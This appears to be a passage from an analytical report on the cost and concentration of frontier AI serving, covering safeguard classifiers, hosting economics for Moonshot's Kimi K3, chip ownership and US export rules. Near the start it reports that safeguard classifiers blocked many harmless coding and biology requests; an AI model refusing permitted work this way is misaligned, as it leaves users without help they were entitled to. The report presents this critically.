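If the larger classifier costs half as much to run as the model's answer, it adds 1% to the cost of answering when it checks 2% of conversations, and 50% when it checks all of them.

These figures come from earlier systems, and Fable 5's classifiers cover more subjects. Anthropic's launch posts don't say how much extra computing the classifiers need. If it is similar to the 2026 design, the safeguards have almost no effect on how many people Anthropic can serve. If it is 23.7%, they would add noticeably to the price.

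Safeguards also lead to worse answers for users. At launch, fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions involved a switch to Opus 4.8, but most requests about biology and chemistry triggered one. The classifier Anthropic added in June also blocked more harmless coding requests. For Fable 5.1, the company reported 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions and, for some users, about 60% fewer on cybersecurity (Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*). Switching to Opus 4.8 probably saves compute, since it costs half as much per token, so frequent false alarms harm users more than the provider's budget.

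### Abilities that few people can buy

Companies offer some features only to the customers who pay most. Anthropic reserves standard access to its Fable models for its more expensive plans, and Sora had similar tiers before it closed. Sora's $20 plan allowed videos of up to 15 seconds, while its $200 plan allowed up to 25 seconds at a higher resolution, which meant generating nearly four times as many pixels for the longest videos.

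Very large teams of agents are too expensive for nearly everyone. Developers run them for their own research, on a scale that no ordinary subscription would cover. Suppose 1,000 agents each write 50 tokens per second for a day, and each rereads 100,000 cached tokens for every 500 it writes. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives prices of $40 per million output tokens and $0.20 per million tokens read from the cache. At those prices, the day's output and cache reads would cost about $346,000.

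| | Tokens per day | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 4.3 billion | $173,000 |
| Cached input | 864 billion | $173,000 |
| Total | 868 billion | $346,000 |

About 1,700 Ultra subscribers pay that much in a month. A developer can run the same team for the cost of the chips, which is less than the API price, but if customers are waiting, it also gives up sales to them. It should therefore run the team only if it expects the results to be worth more than those sales. Running the team is easier to justify for research that could improve the developer's next model.

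Some abilities stay in-house because of safeguards rather than cost. Anthropic reported in June that Mythos 5 had worked largely on its own for more than a week on a genomics project, using data from 138 animal species. At 50 tokens per second, a single agent would write about 30 million tokens in a week. That output would have cost roughly $1,500 at the prices of the time, not counting input or the project's own computing. Many laboratories could afford that, but they couldn't do the same work with Fable 5 because its safeguards passed most biology requests to Opus 4.8.

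## Working out who can offer a frontier model

To offer a frontier model to the public, a provider needs the model, chips to run it, a site with power, money it can commit years ahead, and enough steady traffic to fill its batches. The table shows how four kinds of organisation usually meet these needs.

| Need | Cloud company's own laboratory | Independent laboratory | Host of open-weight models | Government or university |
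|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Trains its own | Trains its own | Downloads one | Downloads one or trains a small one |
| Chips | Owns them | Mostly rents | Rents or owns a small fleet | Owns a shared supercomputer |
| Site | Owns most | Mostly rents | Rents | Owns |
| Money for years ahead | Profits from other businesses | Investors and customers | Little | Public budgets |
| Steady traffic | Its own products and cloud customers | Its own apps and API | Shared with rival hosts | Uneven |

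Google comes closest to having everything needed to offer a frontier model. It trains Gemini and designs its own chips, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that it owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic have leading models and many customers, but rent most of their chips, partly from cloud companies that sell rival models. A hosting company avoids the cost of research by downloading a model that another company trained. Governments and universities own some large computers, but scientists in many fields share them.

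### How much traffic a host needs

Large batches make tokens cheaper, so a host with few customers pays more for each token. Moonshot's Kimi K3, launched on 16 July 2026, gives an idea of the scale needed. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost three times as many as Kimi K2.6, and its weights take up 1.56 TB. A single server with eight of Nvidia's B300 GPUs can hold the model, since it has 2.3 TB of GPU memory. But Thunder Compute, which rents out GPUs, reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators for serving customers. Each token goes to 16 of the model's 896 experts, which creates heavy traffic between chips.

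At an illustrative $4 per chip-hour, 64 chips cost $256 an hour, or about $2.2 million a year. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Low) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* gives the usual price as $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. The average comes to $2.31 if seven tokens in ten are cached text, two are new input and one is output. To cover the rent, a host has to sell

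256 / 2.31 ≈ 111 million tokens an hour

About 11 million of those tokens are output. At 35 tokens per second for each user, producing them requires 88 answers in progress at all times. Roughly 2,100 customers would be enough if each kept one answer going for an hour a day, spread evenly over the day. With a quarter of that traffic, the host's cost would rise to $9.24 per million tokens, four times the price. With more than 88 answers in progress, the host makes a profit. SemiAnalysis ran Moonshot's smaller models with about 1,203 simultaneous requests.

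To fill its quiet hours, the host Doubleword sells K3 at half price for overnight jobs.

Serving therefore requires a minimum scale, but a small company can reach it. Developing a frontier model requires a far larger scale. Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2026, or about 60 cents for each dollar of revenue. A rival with the same research budget and a tenth of the revenue would spend about $6 for each dollar.

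### How far behind the open models are

Open-weight models let a host skip that research, but they lag behind the best closed models. Epoch AI compared the best open and closed models on its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. From January to May 2026, open models trailed by four months on average. The gap in scores was about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In an earlier measurement, from October 2025, the lag was around three months.

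OpenAI released GPT-5.1 about three months after GPT-5. At that pace, a host can offer models roughly equivalent to those a leading laboratory's customers have recently stopped using. Moonshot's K3 roughly fits this pattern. In Moonshot's own tests, it generally did better than GPT-5.5, then almost three months old, but worse than Claude Fable 5, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*.

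Open-weight models lag further behind closed ones in some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months for cybersecurity and about seven for working out from photographs how to assemble furniture. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months in cybersecurity. A customer who needs these skills has more reason to pay for a closed model.

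Some people don't need a host. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind frontier models.

### How many companies host the largest models

The number of hosts and their prices show how much competition open weights create. The table counts the developer as one of the hosts.

| Model | Parameters | Hosts | Cheapest immediate service, compared with the developer's price |
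|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | 22 | 22% less |
| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 9, two days after launch | 10% less |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | At least 9 | 5% less for input |

Token Monopoly's *Best value Kimi K2.6 API providers* compares monthly bills for 150 million input tokens and 30 million output tokens. The cheapest host charged $204, Moonshot $263 and the most expensive $315. Artificial Analysis tracks seven hosts for K3, and Doubleword and DeepInfra also sell it. DeepInfra charges $2.85 per million input tokens, slightly less than Moonshot's $3.

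K3 needs more chips than K2.6, which rules out some hosts, but its licence probably explains more of the difference in price. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, quotes a new condition in the licence. Companies that sell access to models must sign an agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if they and their affiliates together take in more than $20 million over any 12 months. Seven hosts were selling K3 on the day Moonshot published the weights, most of them at Moonshot's price.

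Almost every cloud company that resells models earns more than $20 million, and Moonshot probably takes a share of the revenue, according to Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope*. By the estimate above, a new company could run eight copies of K3 and cover its rent with about $18 million of revenue, which would keep it under the $20 million limit. But it would have to sign an agreement once its revenue passed that limit.

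Hosts had no such agreement for K2.6. Eleven charged less than Moonshot, but seven others charged the same, so matching prices don't prove that a contract fixed them. Some hosts may copy the developer's price.

Hosts that charge the same per token can still compete on speed and on how well they reuse caches. In Artificial Analysis' tests, Nebius averaged 3.4 minutes and $1.81 per task with K3. The third-fastest host took 6.9 minutes, and the third-cheapest charged $1.93.

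Large open models aren't always much cheaper than closed ones. Tunguz (2026) calculated in July that the median open-weight frontier model cost about 15% less than GPT-5.2, which was then seven months old. DeepSeek's small V4 Flash cost about 90% less. Open weights have therefore lowered the price of small models more than that of the largest ones.

### Who has the world's chips

The leading laboratories don't use most of the world's AI compute. By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of these were running, assuming installation took three months.

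| User at the end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Approximate share of running chips |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 10–15% |
| Anthropic | Over 1 million | At least 6% |
| xAI | 0.6–0.7 million | 4% |
| Frontier laboratories at Google and Meta | Uncertain | 15% |
| Everyone else | The remainder | Over half |

The shares for Google and Meta are the least certain, because both companies also use chips to rank posts, videos and advertisements, and Google rents many to cloud customers. Epoch AI assumes that each company's frontier laboratory gets about half of the company's chips. The table leaves out chips that cloud companies use to run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, which could add another 5%.

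"Everyone else" includes smaller developers and hosts of open-weight models, along with companies that use AI for images, biology or robotics. Their chips are already in use, so a new provider has to outbid somebody for them.

OpenAI and Anthropic are taking a growing share. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's total roughly tripled in 2025. Epoch AI found that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of almost $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If the two companies start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple theirs every year while the total triples, their share after t years is

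20% × (4/3)^t

which is 41% after two and a half years and 84% after five. Epoch AI offers this as a simple illustration, not a forecast, because the two companies would have to keep finding the money. But their growth already affects others. Epoch AI thinks they are the most likely cause of a rise of about 30% in GPU rental prices in early 2026. A rise of that size would take the K3 host's rent from $4 to $5.20 per chip-hour, so it would need 114 answers in progress instead of 88 to cover it.

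### Moonshot's shortage of chips

Moonshot suspended new subscriptions three days after it launched K3. Shen (2026), in *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*, reports the company as saying that demand had come close to the limits of its GPU capacity. Existing subscribers kept their access, and Moonshot planned to admit new ones in batches. Many users found K3 noticeably slower than the leading American models.

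The suspension alone doesn't show that US export controls caused Moonshot's shortage. A popular launch can overwhelm any provider, and GitHub and Anthropic also had to ration access that year. Moonshot had less money than its American rivals, too. It raised $3.9 billion between late 2025 and May 2026, according to Forkast (2026), while OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025. But the controls do make a shortage harder to fix. Anthropic could lease a rival's data centre within weeks, whereas a Chinese company can't freely buy or rent the same chips.

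Publishing the weights gave Moonshot another way to reach users. Kyle Chan, who studies China's technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Scientific American that doing so can "unlock all that extra compute capacity" that other companies have built. Chan thinks the controls make publishing weights more attractive to Chinese developers but don't fully explain why they do it. Other reasons, according to Interconnected, are that Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed and attracted few users, and that some customers won't send sensitive data to a Chinese company's servers. K3's licence lets companies and researchers run the model internally without paying.

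### The November 2026 export rule

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, though it has not tightened these restrictions every year. In January 2026, it began to review exports of chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case instead of refusing them by default, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). In May, it confirmed that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies also need licences, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

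Chinese companies could still rent chips in somebody else's data centre abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, closed much of this route with a rule that took effect on 19 November. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using remote computing to get around the limits on shipments. Under the rule, as described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". Data centres that already provided that much have 90 days to get a licence or risk losing access to future exports.

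Total processing performance is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For a B300, that is 15,000 × 4, or 60,000, so the threshold is

12,000,000 / 60,000 = 200 chips

Two hundred chips are enough for three copies of K3 at 64 chips each. The rule also counts linked data centres together, so a customer can't avoid it by splitting the work between them.

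Moonshot had been looking for capacity in several places. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* reports that it mainly wanted chips for serving, though it also asked about training. The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* cites two sources who say Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia after the new rule came out. At $4 per chip per hour, the money would have paid for about 4,300 chips for a year.

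Documents seen by Bloomberg appear to show Moonshot renting 32 servers with B300 chips inside China, where US rules ban them. Moonshot disputes the documents (Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). If each server has the usual eight GPUs, the 32 servers could run four copies of K3.

Unnamed sources told Reuters that Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, and expects to take 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing (The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026)). Lengthening the interval from six months to 12 would raise the average age of a company's newest model from three months to six. If other open-model developers slowed down equally, and each new model still came as close to the frontier as before, open models' average lag would grow from about four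 months to seven.

Larger Chinese companies are also slowing down. Tencent announced in November that its next model would be late, and Alibaba expects its cloud business to grow more slowly until 2028. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) reports that an analyst at Counterpoint Research blamed US chip curbs for the delays to Chinese models.

### Huawei's chips and the case for scarcity

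Chinese companies can also use chips made in China. DeepSeek has deployed its V4 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to *US-China AI War Escalates*, an article in the minor newsletter Daily AI Bites. That makes Huawei a possible supplier for serving large models, but we can infer little from this about cost or volume. US officials estimated in 2025 that Huawei could make no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. Broadcom now ships that many TPUs to Google in a little over three weeks. Experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) think the latest curbs will reduce China's access to chips in the short term but give it more reason to develop its own.

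Some observers think scarcity has made Chinese developers more efficient. DW describes an approach based on open models that are "good enough" instead of the most advanced. DeepSeek's small caches and its limits on traffic between servers fit this account. Moonshot also claims that K3's design delivers 2.5 times as much intelligence per unit of compute, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). If that figure is right, a laboratory could match an older design with 40% of the chips.

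But people often overstate the savings. A widely quoted figure of about $5.6 million for training DeepSeek-V3 covers only the final run. Allen points out in *Written Testimony* that it excludes hundreds of earlier experiments, later fine-tuning and the cost of serving. American labs also want cheaper models, and they can copy the methods that Chinese companies publish. Moonshot, for example, released parts of K3's serving software along with the weights.

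Epoch AI found that since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, and never by less than four. Scarcity may have led Chinese researchers to focus on efficiency, but it hasn't given them an overall lead.

Analysts quoted in Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China's burgeoning AI efforts* (2026) saw K3 as a sign that the controls have limits. The model's quality supports that view, but K3 was slow and Moonshot had to turn customers away. The chip shortage therefore showed more clearly in the number of people Moonshot could serve than in the quality of the model it could train. If Moonshot does release models less often, the controls will have begun to affect training as well.

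### Countries without large data centres

Researchers at the University of Oxford counted only 32 countries with specialised AI data centres in 2025. People elsewhere can still use frontier models, because distance adds little to the time an answer takes, but they depend on decisions made abroad. When the United States barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, everyone lost access for 18 days.

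The November rule also makes it harder for some countries to build their own capacity. It requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because the US government fears that companies there will pass them on to China. Qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt, although the exporter must report the shipments. An American cloud company can therefore bring chips to Brazil more easily than a Brazilian one can.

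Governments can build public computers instead. Alps, a Swiss supercomputer with about 10,750 Nvidia GH200 chips, is one of the larger examples. It has roughly 0.6% of the computing power that OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Swiss researchers used it to train Apertus, an open model with 70 billion parameters, which they released in September 2025. Switzerland now has a model whose training is controlled by Swiss researchers, but at a fortieth of K3's size, Apertus is not a frontier model.

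A training run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy all of Alps for about nine months at 40% utilisation. If experiments and other preliminary work took nine times as much compute as the final run, as Denain and Wu estimated for OpenAI in 2024, the whole project would take over seven years.

Serving is much more realistic. Alps has enough chips for 168 copies of K3 at 64 chips each. If each copy handled 88 answers at once, the machine could produce about 14,800 at a time. If demand were perfectly even, that would be enough to give about 4.5 million people ten 1,000-token answers a day. Real demand has peaks, and the scientists who use Alps would have to stop their other work. But a public computer a tenth of this size could serve a country's universities or civil service. The government would need an open-weight model, staff to run it and money to replace the chips every few years.

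### Why so few companies offer frontier models

Large companies are more efficient mainly in research, where the cost is the same however many customers share it. Size helps much less in serving, because a few thousand regular users can keep a copy of even K3 reasonably busy. Large providers get cheaper chips and can smooth out their demand, but 22 companies still found it worthwhile to host K2.6.

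Others worry more about gatekeeping, where companies that control a scarce input decide who may compete. Google owns chips that its rivals need, but there is little evidence that it or Amazon uses its chips to shut out rivals. Both rent large numbers of chips to Anthropic, and when Google limited how much Gemini capacity Meta could buy in 2026, it limited other customers too. Moonshot's licence is a clearer case of gatekeeping because it lets Moonshot decide which large companies may sell K3, even though anyone can download the model.

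The concentration could also be a temporary result of the chip shortage. If so, rental prices should fall as new sites open, and more hosts should appear. That may take time if, as Stewart reports, demand for tokens is still growing much faster than supply. Cheaper chips would help hosts more than new developers, who would still have to pay for research that a competitor could overtake within months.

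Government policy on open weights could affect who can offer a frontier model more than the price of chips does. CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute* describes three positions in the American debate. The White House has reportedly proposed banning Chinese open-weight models to protect American companies from being out-competed. Anthropic opposes a ban but wants every sufficiently capable model to pass safety tests before release, whether or not its weights are open. Much of the rest of the industry argues that open models are safer because more people can test them.

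K3's licence would make a ban easier to enforce. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, has argued that courts might treat downloading weights as an exempt transfer of information. But Interconnected points out that a signed contract with Moonshot is plainly a business transaction, which the government has clearer powers to block. American hosts would still have Ergo and other domestic open models, though they would lose K3, the largest open model they now sell.
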